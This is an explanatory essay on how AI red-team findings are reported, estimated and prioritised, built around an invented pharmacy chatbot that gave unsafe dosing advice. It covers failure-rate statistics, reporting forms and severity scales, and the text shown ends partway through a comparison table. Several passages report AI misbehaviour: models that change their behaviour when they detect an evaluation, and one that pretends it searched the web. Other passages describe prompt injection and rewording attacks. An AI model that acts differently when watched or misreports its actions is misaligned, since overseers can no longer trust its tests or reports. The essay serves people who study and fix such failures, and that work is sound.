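# Communicating uncertain AI failure risks to engineers who must act on them

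## What a red team finding is and who decides what to do about it

AI red teaming means deliberately provoking failures in an AI system so that its makers can learn about them before customers or attackers do. Testers pose as a scammer, a person in distress or an ordinary user, and try to get the system to leak data, give dangerous advice or take unauthorised actions. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. In the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations, red stood for the Soviet Union, and by the 1980s the US National Security Agency was using red teams to probe classified computer systems. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or in security. Less than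 a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise until then.

A red team finding is a failure that testers provoked, together with their record of how they did it. The testers usually cannot fix the failure themselves. Product engineers, who build or maintain the product (now often by directing AI coding agents), must decide from the testers' description whether the failure deserves their time. Testers tend to give the least detail about what the engineers most need to know, which is how often the failure will happen in use and how much harm it will do.

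This discussion uses one invented example throughout. A pharmacy's chat assistant gave unsafe dosing advice in 3 of 400 test conversations, and nobody knows anything more.

### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability, incident

People from different trades use the words "flaw", "incident", "hazard" and "vulnerability" differently. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had to define them in *FLARE-AI* because they were building a common form for reporting AI problems to many companies and databases at once. Their broadest term is "flaw", which covers any conditions or behaviour that let an AI system break a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. An incident is a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. "Hazard" and "vulnerability" have identical definitions: a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers prefer "hazard",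 while security professionals prefer "vulnerability", mostly for threats to software.

The form sorts reports with yes/no questions, including whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The pharmacy assistant gave its three answers in tests, so they are evidence of a flaw rather than an incident. A wrong dose could harm a customer without anyone intending it, so "hazard" is the natural word. A security specialist who saw a way to trigger the advice on purpose would call the same flaw a vulnerability and might send it to a different team.

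### From discovery to retest

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's AI Red Team, a central group that dates from 2018 and had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. According to a note to a diagram in the paper, the red team only identifies risks and leaves mitigations to the product teams, which have the resources to develop them.

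The central team tests the models and products that the company has designated high-risk, while product teams generally red team the others themselves, according to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a disclosure on the OECD's website. The central team could hardly test everything. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) states that the AI Red Team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, and that the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release in the twelve months to June 2026. The people who find failures are therefore furthest removed from the people who fix them when the product is high-risk, because a separate team tests those products.

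In its 2025 red teaming guide, Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) requires that whoever plans and runs the attacks be independent of the manager in charge of the product. The roles it sets out fit the pharmacy finding well. An "attack planner" would run the 400 conversations and keep the record, with help from domain experts, who for healthcare include pharmacists, doctors, nurses and lawyers who know medical law. The attack planner then drafts a report, which the experts and the product's manager review. Where needed, the people who manage risk for the whole organisation also review it and consider how the finding could affect the business.

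When Microsoft's red team describes a finding, it lists the system tested, the actor the testers imitated, the tactics and techniques used, the steps for repeating the attack, the weakness behind it and the impact. Bullwinkel and colleagues present five case studies in this format, and none has a line for how often the failure is likely to occur.

The next step is triage, when somebody decides which reports to act on, in what order, and who will do it. At Microsoft, the Security Response Center triages reports from sources that include outside researchers. It received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. In Microsoft's breakdown of cases, 28 percent are labeled "not a vulnerability", 7.4 percent "not a safety harm" and 4.5 percent "no repro", meaning nobody could reproduce the failure. In total, the company did not confirm the problem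 the reporter saw in about two cases in five. The internal red team's own findings may fare quite differently.

In Japan AISI's scheme, the product's manager decides what to do about a finding, draws up an improvement plan and makes sure it is carried out, in consultation with the risk managers. The institute divides the exercise into fifteen steps, starting with the decision to launch a red team. Only the last two cover repair, which means carrying out the plan, then following up and red teaming again if necessary.

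The change can be quick. In one of Microsoft's case studies, testers found that a video-processing application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media component, and that a malicious file could make the service access internal resources. The product team installed a secure version and moved the component to an environment without network access. This was an ordinary software bug in an AI product, and the fix was obvious to everyone.

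A change counts as a fix only if it lowers the failure rate or the harm, and confirming that takes a retest. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) presents RAMPART, a tool that lets engineers turn red team findings into tests that run again whenever the product changes. Engineers write and run the tests and treat failures like any other bug. They also need to try variants of the original attack, since a patch may stop only the wording the testers used. Most teams still do this by hand, in an ad hoc way. Because a model's behaviour can differ between runs, RAMPART can repeat a test and apply a pass rule, but a person has to choose the threshold. In Microsoft's example, an action must be safe in at least 80 percent of runs. The pharmacy assistant would easily pass that rule, since it gave no unsafe advice in 397 of 400 conversations, but 80 percent is presumably too low a threshold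 for dosing advice.

### Why these findings are less certain than ordinary bugs

An engineer who receives a conventional security report can usually reproduce the problem, explain it and rate its severity, meaning how bad the result would be if the failure happened. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, this is harder when the report concerns harmful output from an AI model. The testers have a prompt that produced a harmful response once, but they may not know how likely that prompt, or one like it, is to do so again. They have little insight into why it worked, and whether the response was harmful can be a matter of opinion.

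A failure can be hard to reproduce partly because language models usually choose somewhat randomly among possible next words. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports figures for refusals of harmful requests. With the temperature held fixed between runs, models flipped between refusing and complying at an average rate of 19.4 percent at temperature 1.0 and 7.8 percent at temperature 0, where one would expect almost no variation. A single run per prompt misclassified 7.6 percent of prompts, and reaching 98 percent reliability took ten or more runs. An engineer who reruns one of the three bad pharmacy conversations once and gets a safe answer has therefore learned little, but could easily write "no repro" on the ticket anyway.

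Reviewers for Microsoft's image team checked more than 2,000 pictures from the MAI-Image-2 model and found a very small number that might be harmful. Further tests produced such pictures only occasionally, which the team took as a sign of random variation rather than a predictable failure. That interpretation is reasonable, but a random failure still reaches people if enough of them use the product.

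Likelihood here means how often the failure will happen in real use, which is what a red team knows least about, over a stated period. It depends on exposure, the number of real uses in which the conditions for the failure arise, and testers do not observe that. They choose prompts that they expect to cause trouble. Customers will see a lower failure rate than 3 in 400 if the 400 pharmacy conversations were unusually tricky, but they could see a higher one if the testers never thought of the questions customers actually ask. The model may also behave differently under test. Microsoft's researchers found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, changed their behaviour when they detected an evaluation, and complied with harmful requests more often when the prompt presented them as hypothetical or free of consequences. A tester who writes "imagine that"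 may therefore record failures that happen mostly in tests.

All this affects confidence, meaning how well the evidence supports a stated severity or likelihood. A report can rate a failure as severe and likely with almost no evidence that it is likely.

Disagreement about harm is worst where no outside standard exists. In another of Microsoft's case studies, testers asked an image generator for scenes with "a secretary" or "a boss" without giving a gender, produced 50 images per prompt and labelled the genders by hand. They could count the genders, but deciding whether a given count amounts to harm requires a policy detailed enough to cover it. The doubtful pictures from MAI-Image-2 included one of a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. Dosing advice is much easier to check than a picture like that, though somebody still had to judge that the three answers were unsafe and not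 merely incomplete.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a small code change is often enough to fix a software vulnerability, whereas many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. Its example is the adversarial image, altered so that a classifier misreads it, which researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress. The difference is one of degree, since the paper also mentions Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors that engineers have never been able to patch in general. Still, an engineer with a misbehaving model often has no faulty line to correct. The options are to retrain the model, with effects that are hard to foresee, or to put a filter around it, which will make some mistakes of its own.

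A child safety review of Microsoft's earlier image model, MAI-Image-1, found that the model might draw children when the request only implied them, such as "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the safety filter more sensitive. The filter then blocked more images, including some harmless ones, and the team judged this an acceptable trade-off. A pharmacy that filtered dosing answers would face a similar trade-off, since a filter strict enough to stop every unsafe dose would probably stop some correct ones, and a customer who gets no answer may guess.

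Problems take more work to fix when they are found late. Microsoft acknowledges that a system is largely built by the time a red team raises a design problem, and *Organization Matters* (2025) describes resistance inside companies to findings that require rework when testing was "the last pass".

### Five outcomes, and the decision not to fix

Suppose the pharmacy finding reaches a product engineer. Researchers who want to know whether the report worked could measure any of these:

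1. The engineer understands it, and can state correctly what happened and what remains unknown.
2. The engineer ranks it highly against other work.
3. Someone with the authority to do so decides to act.
4. The team closes the ticket, its entry for the problem in the tracking system.
5. On retest, the assistant gives unsafe dosing advice less often.

Progress on one of these does not guarantee progress on the next. An engineer who understands how little 3 in 400 reveals about real use may rank the finding lower for that reason. Readers who misunderstand a frightening report may rank it high. A team can decide to act and run out of time. A ticket may close because someone repaired the product, because the report duplicated another one, or because nobody could reproduce the failure. The meaning of a study's "fix rate", the share of reported issues that got resolved, therefore depends on what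 counted as resolved. Only the retest gives direct evidence about whether customers are safer, and even that evidence comes from test conversations.

An organisation can also reasonably decide to leave a failure unfixed. Majumdar and colleagues argue that organisations need not address every risk a red team identifies, but must track the findings, rank them by risk, apply mitigations and check that these cause no new problems. They consider red teaming without these steps to be only for show. A risk acceptance is a recorded decision by a named person to leave a known failure unfixed. Microsoft has a similar rule for teams that deploy other companies' AI applications. Where the risks call for it, these teams evaluate likelihood and impact, apply mitigations, and record the remaining risk and their reasons for going ahead.

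Dismissing a finding differs from accepting its risk because a dismissal leaves no reasoning behind. If the pharmacy's product manager signs a note that accepts the dosing failure for three months and explains why, a pharmacist can object to the explanation. If the manager types "edge case" and closes the ticket, the pharmacist has no argument to object to, and the next person to find the failure will have no earlier reasoning to work from. Both decisions look like successes in a count of closed tickets and like failures on a retest, so a study has to examine the recorded reasons to distinguish them.

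## Calculating how likely and how costly a failure is

The pharmacy's testers got three unsafe answers in 400 conversations, a rate of 0.75 percent. That estimate is imprecise because it is based on only three unsafe answers. Another 400 conversations with the same assistant could well produce one unsafe answer, or six.

For three failures in 400 conversations, the exact 95 percent confidence interval for the true failure rate runs from about 0.15 percent to about 2.2 percent. There would be a 2.5 percent chance of seeing three or more failures if the true rate were at the lower end, and the same chance of seeing three or fewer if it were at the upper end. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95 percent of the time.

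Suppose customers have 50,000 relevant conversations with the assistant each month. If the tests resembled real use, the pharmacy should expect about 375 unsafe answers a month, though the test results are consistent with anything from 77 to 1,090. But if only 1 real conversation in 100 meets the testers' conditions, such as a customer taking two drugs that interact, the range is about 0.8 to 11 a month.

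The two ends of the interval differ by a factor of 14, while the two assumptions about exposure differ by a factor of 100. More testing narrows the interval but not the gap between the assumptions. If the team ran 4,000 conversations and saw 30 failures, the interval would shrink to between 0.5 and 1.1 percent, but the team still wouldn't know whether to expect a few unsafe answers a month or a few hundred.

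The interval also depends on the 400 conversations being independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely. Testers break this assumption when they write several versions of the same scenario. If they wrote 20 dosing scenarios, ran 20 versions of each, and got all three failures from the same scenario, the assistant failed on 1 scenario in 20. The exact interval for that result runs from 0.1 to 25 percent of scenarios. An engineer who reads "3 of 400" should ask how many different situations the testers tried.

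### Measuring exposure with real traffic

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives unusually direct evidence of how far failure rates in tests can be from those in real use. It compared GPT-5.4's failure rates on "challenging prompts", real user messages that had made earlier models misbehave, with its failure rates in about 700,000 ordinary ChatGPT conversations from March 2026.

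| Type of output | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in real use | Test rate divided by real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

A team that ranked these problems by test rate would put violence well above sexual content, even though sexual content was eight times as common as violence in real use. It would also miss non-violent wrongdoing. No single conversion factor would correct the test rates, because the ratio between test and real-use rates varies twentyfold even among the categories where the tests found problems. If the pharmacy's test conversations were as unrepresentative as OpenAI's violence or sexual content prompts, the expected 375 unsafe answers a month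 would drop to between 0.3 and 6. The pharmacy's testers may have been much less selective, but the report doesn't include enough information to tell.

Models' reactions to being tested can add to the gap. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models on long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the safety evaluations than in comparable situations in production. Telling a model the purpose of the evaluation made a significant difference, and a wrong description of the purpose lowered its score, but telling it only that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. So tests can overstate the failure rate in production even when the tasks look alike.

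Williams and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by replaying conversations that users had held with an earlier model. They removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies was the forecast. After release, the same grader measured the real rate.

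The forecasts were good enough to be useful. On average, they were off by a factor of about 1.75. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, replay predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. In the categories where challenging prompts also gave a prediction, replay was right 92 percent of the time and the prompts were right 54 percent, barely better than chance.

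On GPT-5.4, however, replay was no more accurate on average than assuming that the new model would fail as often as the previous one. That assumption gave a better forecast in 9 of the 20 categories. The worst replay forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. They attribute this 21-fold error mostly to differences between the replay software and the real product.

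OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 now gives both scores on difficult prompts and estimated rates on production-like traffic. Teams without private logs can replay public conversations instead, but the estimates are less accurate. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose to a factor of 2.44.

A pharmacy that already has an assistant can make a first estimate of exposure from its own logs, without a model. Someone could read 300 randomly chosen past conversations and count those that meet the testers' conditions. Finding 3 would put exposure between 0.2 and 2.9 percent, which would rule out hundreds of unsafe answers a month from this failure.

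### What a run without failures shows

Suppose the testers had found nothing in 400 conversations. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, log(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and warns surgeons against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

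For 400 clean conversations, the rule gives 3/400, or 0.75 percent. This is the same rate the testers observed, so a perfect score on a test this size would not have ruled out the problem they found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise says of the company's alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

O’Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, specifies that the rule requires independent trials with a constant chance of failure. The rule also requires deciding what counts as the sample before seeing the results. A reader of *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet* (2010), a blog post about the rule, asked whether a proofreader who finds an error on page one and none on the next 300 pages could analyse the clean pages separately. Doing so would understate the error rate, just as deleting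 the three bad conversations and reporting 397 good ones would.

An engineer who receives the ticket may try to reproduce the failure. If each attempt has a 0.75 percent chance of producing it, the chance of seeing nothing in 20 attempts is 0.9925²⁰, or 86 percent. The engineer will probably then conclude that the problem has gone away or never existed, but 20 safe answers are almost no evidence of that. Someone who began with even odds that the failure was real should lower that probability only from 50 to 46 percent. It takes about 92 attempts to have an even chance of seeing the failure at least once, and about 400 to have a 95 percent chance.

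This calculation assumes that every conversation has the same failure rate, which may not be true. Three of the 400 conversations might fail every time and the rest never, in which case the engineer can reproduce the problem at the first attempt by copying one of the three exactly. Or all 400 might fail 0.75 percent of the time, and the three failures happened by chance. If the testers ran each conversation once, their results fit both explanations. Rerunning each of the three failed conversations 20 times takes 60 runs and would usually show which explanation is right, provided that the engineer uses the product's normal settings. At temperature 0, a model's answers vary much less, so 20 runs of one prompt can provide little more evidence than a single run.

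Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that rewording a harmful request often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They had a model rewrite each request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. When asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful answer about 0.02 percent of the time. The rate was 45 percent for the worst rewrite, which asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread". An engineer who retypes a question from memory may therefore be testing a different failure.

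A retest after a fix also needs many conversations. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent, the pharmacy needs about 3,000 conversations without a failure, the point at which 0.999ⁿ falls to 0.05. If one failure occurs, it needs about 4,700. Repeating the original 400 conversations is far too little. If the fix had done nothing, each of the three failures would have been equally likely to occur in either set of 400, so all three would occur in the first set by chance one time in eight.

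The retest conversations also have to be new ones from the same pool, since a fix may catch only the three known failures.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Replaying traffic does not help much with very rare failures. As Williams and colleagues point out, something that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of 1 million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to extrapolate from small tests. It relies on the fact that a prompt which produced a safe answer may still have a measurable chance of producing a dangerous one. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, call this the prompt's elicitation probability, p. The method has five steps:

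1. Collect test prompts from the same pool as the prompts that users will send.
2. Estimate p for each prompt, for example by sampling many replies and counting the bad ones.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which increases with p.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find S, the fraction of test prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b.
5. To forecast the worst of n prompts in real use, set S = 1/n and solve for the score, ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Then convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

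The straight line in step 4 comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, these maxima follow one of three types of distribution. For one type, the Gumbel, the line is straight far enough out in the tail. Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel partly by analogy with how language models improve with more training, so the main support for this choice is how accurate the forecasts are.

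Suppose the pharmacy samples many replies to each of its 400 test conversations and finds that 20 percent of replies give unsafe advice in the worst conversation and 2 percent do in the tenth worst. A line through those two points has a ≈ −2.6 and b ≈ −7.2. Extended to 50,000 conversations, the line predicts that about 78 percent of replies in the worst one will give unsafe advice. A month's customers therefore probably include someone who asks in a way that usually gets unsafe advice and that the testers never came across.

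Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all their settings, they came that close 72 percent of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 log scale) because some forecasts missed by several orders of magnitude. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the new method.

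Most of those tests measured the chance that the model would produce one exact sentence, which takes little compute but is a poor proxy for harm. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, and the researchers correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time in 75 percent of cases.

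None of the experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000 or let the prompts change between test and use. Prompts do change when an attacker learns from failed attempts, or when a pharmacy starts serving a new group of patients. And because the fit uses only ten points, a few odd prompts can change the slope of the line.

Sampling thousands of replies per prompt can reveal failures that a single reply misses, but it takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to models with safety training, without trying to get around that training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests on a single try, and to 74 percent at least once in 10,000 tries. To reduce the number of samples needed, the researchers altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from this unsafe version, and weighted each reply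 by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This technique, called importance sampling, gave similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, which a pharmacy that rents its model from another company will not have.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that only requires sending prompts to the model. It estimates the chance of a rare event in stages. If a tenth of prompts produce long replies, a tenth of long replies are very long, and a tenth of very long replies are extreme, then the chance of an extreme reply is 1 in 1,000. Each stage is common enough to measure with a small sample, and Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate the chance of runaway output. But the prompts come from a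 mathematical procedure rather than from users, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The pharmacy could use such a method to compare two models, but not to predict how often its model will give unsafe answers next month.

### When a fix is worth its cost

An estimate of likelihood is useful to an engineer if it helps with the decision. The basic rule is to fix a failure when

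likelihood × loss × share of the risk removed > cost of the fix

where likelihood is an expected number of failures and loss is the average harm from each. (A risk matrix, which sorts findings into a grid of likelihood and severity labels, is a rough substitute for this multiplication.)

The pharmacy example covers one year and uses invented costs. A fix costs $30,000, including the retest and the inconvenience to customers whose harmless questions the new filter blocks. It prevents 80 percent of unsafe answers. Most customers who get an unsafe answer notice the mistake or ask a pharmacist, but 1 in 1,000 needs hospital treatment, which costs $20,000. The average loss is therefore $20 per unsafe answer.

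The fix breaks even if there would be 30,000 ÷ (20 × 0.8) = 1,875 unsafe answers a year without it. That is about 156 a month, or 0.31 percent of 50,000 conversations. If all real conversations resembled the tests, the best estimate would be 375 unsafe answers a month, and the fix would prevent $72,000 of harm a year for $30,000. If only 1 in 100 did, the fix would prevent $720 of harm a year, and even the top of the range, 11 unsafe answers a month, would be far below the 156 needed to break even. At a 0.75 percent failure rate, the fix pays for itself if at least 42 percent of real conversations resemble the tests.

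A cautious team might prefer to put the upper end of the interval into the rule, but *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper 95 percent bounds to be conservative can backfire in decisions. In the pharmacy example, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.75 percent after a clean run of 400 conversations, which is above break-even. The team would have to spend $30,000 on a failure that nobody had ever seen, and then do the same for every other failure of similar cost that testers had looked for and not found. Williams and colleagues use a more moderate estimate, which adds half a failure to the count and one to the number of trials. For the same clean run, this gives 0.12 percent, well below break-even. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also notes that combining several pessimistic probabilities gives a result more pessimistic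 than any of them. A team that multiplies the highest plausible failure rate, exposure and loss will end up fixing everything.

It is better to calculate with a central estimate and report the range beside it, though readers may misunderstand the range.

### When to test more first

More information is worth paying for only if it might change the decision. Suppose the pharmacy's team thinks that either all real conversations resemble the tests or only 1 in 100 does, and considers the two cases equally likely. If it fixes the problem at once, it gains $42,000 in the first case and loses about $29,300 in the second, an average gain of about $6,400. If it checks the logs first, it can skip the fix in the second case, which raises the average gain to $21,000. The check is therefore worth up to about $14,600. Waiting would allow about $6,000 of preventable harm a month in the first case, but reading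 300 conversations should take only a day or two.

Running more red team conversations is worth much less here. If the team already knows that exposure is high, there is only about a 7 percent chance that the true failure rate is below the break-even rate of 0.31 percent, and learning the exact rate would be worth about $600 on average. If a pharmacist charges $5 to check each conversation, $600 pays for 120 more, and even 120 safe answers in a row would leave the estimated failure rate above break-even.

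Collecting more data can become worthwhile when the estimated failure rate is close to break-even. If the fix cost $80,000, the break-even rate would be 0.83 percent, and the team could easily be wrong in either direction. Knowing the exact failure rate would then be worth about $15,000, and it would be sensible to spend $5,000 on another 1,000 conversations.

This suggests that before adding to the 400 tests, someone should calculate the break-even point and ask which unknown quantity could move the answer across it. In this example, that quantity is exposure. Red teams do not always do this first.

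### Losses that are hard to price

The main objection to this kind of calculation is that some of the numbers are made up even in real cases. A wrong dose can kill someone, but many people refuse to put a price on a death, and nobody knows how often an unsafe answer would lead to one. Multiplying a guess by a moral judgement can give a false impression of precision.

One way to test the objection is to check whether different guesses would change the decision. If we value a death at $10 million, for the sake of argument, and assume that 1 unsafe answer in 100,000 causes one, the average loss per unsafe answer rises by $100 and the break-even point drops from 156 unsafe answers a month to 26. The whole high-exposure range (77 to 1,090) is now above break-even, and the whole low-exposure range (0.8 to 11) is still below it. But if 1 unsafe answer in 10,000 causes a death, break-even drops to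 about 3 a month. That is in the middle of the low-exposure range, so the decision could go either way if exposure is low.

The price of a death matters only when exposure is low. With high exposure, savings on hospital treatment cover the cost of the fix at the best estimate, so the team can go ahead without pricing a life. With low exposure, the team can work out the price per death that a refusal would imply. At 1 death per 10,000 unsafe answers, the fix prevents 0.0036 deaths a year at a net cost of about $29,300, so a manager who rejects it is declining to pay about $8 million per death prevented. At 1 in 100,000, the figure is about $81 million. The manager may have good reasons to decline, such as a better use for the same money, but including these figures in a risk acceptance lets a pharmacist dispute them.

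The objection that the likelihoods are guesses is harder to answer, because testing the assistant can't show how often customers act on bad advice. To estimate that, the team needs pharmacists' experience or records of past dosing errors. The rule also treats all losses alike, whoever bears them. A company that counts only refunds and lawsuits will find fewer fixes worth their cost than one that also counts its customers' hospital bills.

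For catastrophic failures, the calculation can be unusable. Suppose even one such failure a year would be intolerable. With 600,000 conversations a year, the pharmacy would need to show that the rate is below 1 in 600,000, which by the rule of three takes 1.8 million test conversations without a failure. Extrapolation could reduce the number of tests, but an error by a factor of ten or more would be hard to accept. The pharmacy would do better to stop the assistant from giving any doses for the few drugs where a mistake is most likely to be fatal, since that decision does not depend on an estimate of the failure rate.

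## What reporting forms and severity scales ask for

The break-even calculation for the pharmacy needs a count of failures, a count of tests and an estimate of exposure, but an engineer usually receives a completed form and a rating. Most forms and scales reduce likelihood to a single word or replace it with a question about attackers, and few have anywhere to record how strong the evidence is.

### Reporting forms

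Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems, which came from AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. OpenAI's form for security bugs is the shortest, with 7 fields, and the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is the longest, with 53. Between June and August 2025, the researchers also showed early versions of their own form, FLARE-AI, to 49 experts from 32 organisations. They identified five problems:

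1. Many researchers don't know which reporting channels exist.
2. It is often unclear which problems a channel accepts, and different channels sort harms into incompatible categories.
3. Forms collect very different information and omit details that matter for triage.
4. Companies rarely pass reports on, so a reporter may have to complete a separate form for every company with the same flaw.
5. Few forms explain what to do about child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to attach as evidence.

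The triage details that forms leave out are often the ones an engineer needs to start work. Most forms ask only for the model's name, or rely on a free-text box for the version and the access route (a website, a programming interface or another company's product). Only two of the twelve forms, from Google and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, ask whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to. Recipients consider this information critical for deciding what to handle first.

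People reporting flaws wanted short forms, while those receiving the reports wanted detail. Security researchers warned that too many required questions would discourage people from reporting. The FLARE-AI form has up to 30 fields, 6 of them required, and shows a question only if earlier answers make it relevant. For example, it skips the questions about attackers if the reporter answers that the flaw would not help someone with bad intent. The required fields cover the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, its impact, the time and a description. A report can therefore arrive without a severity rating, an estimate of prevalence or steps for reproducing the failure.

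The ratings are coarse even when the reporter fills them in. A sample report in the paper's appendix describes an attack that recovered part of the weights of OpenAI models. The description gives the dimensions of the recovered layer and the size of the error, but the severity field contains only "high" and the prevalence field only "uncommon". The paper defines prevalence as how widespread or how frequent an issue is, so "uncommon" might describe a failure in every conversation with one obscure product or a failure in one in a million conversations with every product.

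FLARE-AI records reproducibility as instructions for repeating the failure, not as the number of attempts that reproduced it. The pharmacy's testers could enter "3 of 400" in an optional field for "statistical validation metrics". None of the fields the paper describes records the reporter's confidence in a rating.

During the consultation, academic researchers pointed out that some problems, such as a model's tendency to flatter its users, look minor for one person but become serious across a population. In response, the form now rates individual and societal harm separately. This is an improvement, but the societal rating already reflects the number of people affected, so a recipient who multiplies it by prevalence will count exposure twice.

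Security researchers tried early versions of the FLARE-AI form by reporting flaws they had already found, and described where they got stuck. This tested whether people could complete the form. Longpre and colleagues left its effect on reporting rates and triage to future work, so there is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI reports lead to faster decisions or more fixes.

### Rated bugs and unrated content

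Microsoft publishes the rules that its Security Response Center uses to rate reports about AI systems. For security flaws, the rating depends mainly on what an attacker could achieve. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Microsoft rates this "critical" if the attacker can steal another user's data without that user doing anything, and "important" if the user has to click on something first. Stealing a highly confidential model is critical, while working out whether a particular record was in the training data is moderate at most.

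Microsoft doesn't rate the severity of harmful content and "at this stage" classifies it only as in or out of scope for investigation. The eleven categories range from help with chemical weapons to inappropriate language, so instructions for making nerve gas and a swear word could get the same label. Reviewers decide on scope using factors such as the depth of the response, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the system. The list doesn't include how often the failure happens.

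The pharmacy finding would fit these categories poorly. "Information Integrity" covers false or incomplete content only when there is an intent to deceive. The self-harm category includes content that encourages behaviour that may lead to physical injury, so a generous reviewer might put the dosing advice there. Microsoft also reserves the right to classify anything not on the list at its discretion.

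The scheme grew out of computer security, which is mostly about attackers. An earlier Microsoft guide to triaging machine learning flaws (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) covered deliberate attacks and left out accidental failures. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which announced the present scheme in 2023, puts a manipulated response out of scope if only the attacker sees it. Reporters should send such cases to the product's feedback channel, as they would other non-security bugs. That makes sense for someone who tricks a chatbot into insulting them, but a customer who asks about a dose could be harmed by a wrong answer that nobody else sees.

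Suppose an engineer has ten open tickets, nine with severity ratings and one marked "in scope". If the tracking system sorts by severity, the unrated ticket will probably end up last or on a separate list. If the team has promised to fix critical bugs within a week, the unrated ticket has no deadline. Outside researchers may also have less reason to look for problems that get no severity rating. Barlow (2026), in *Beyond CVSS*, an article for the bug bounty company Intigriti, notes that traditional reward tables link payment to technical severity and need adapting for AI agents that can produce harmful output while remaining technically secure.

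It is unclear how much this matters at Microsoft, because the published rules give no way to weigh a content problem against a rated bug. Leaving out the rating may help in some cases. Reviewers who can't agree whether a picture is harmful would probably not agree on whether to rate the harm moderate or important, and a mistaken "low" could make a finding easier to overlook than no rating would. A team that handles only content problems could also rank them by its own criteria, but the engineer with ten tickets has no such criteria.

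### One finding on six scales

The table shows roughly how the dosing failure would be rated on six other scales. Several of the ratings depend on how the scorer reads the rules.

| Scale | What it rates | Result for the dosing failure |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1 | Technical severity of a software flaw, from 0 to 10 | 0, 5.3 or 7.5 |
| EPSS | Chance that attackers will exploit a known software flaw within 30 days | No score |
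| SSVC, supplier's version | How soon to work on a repair | Scheduled |
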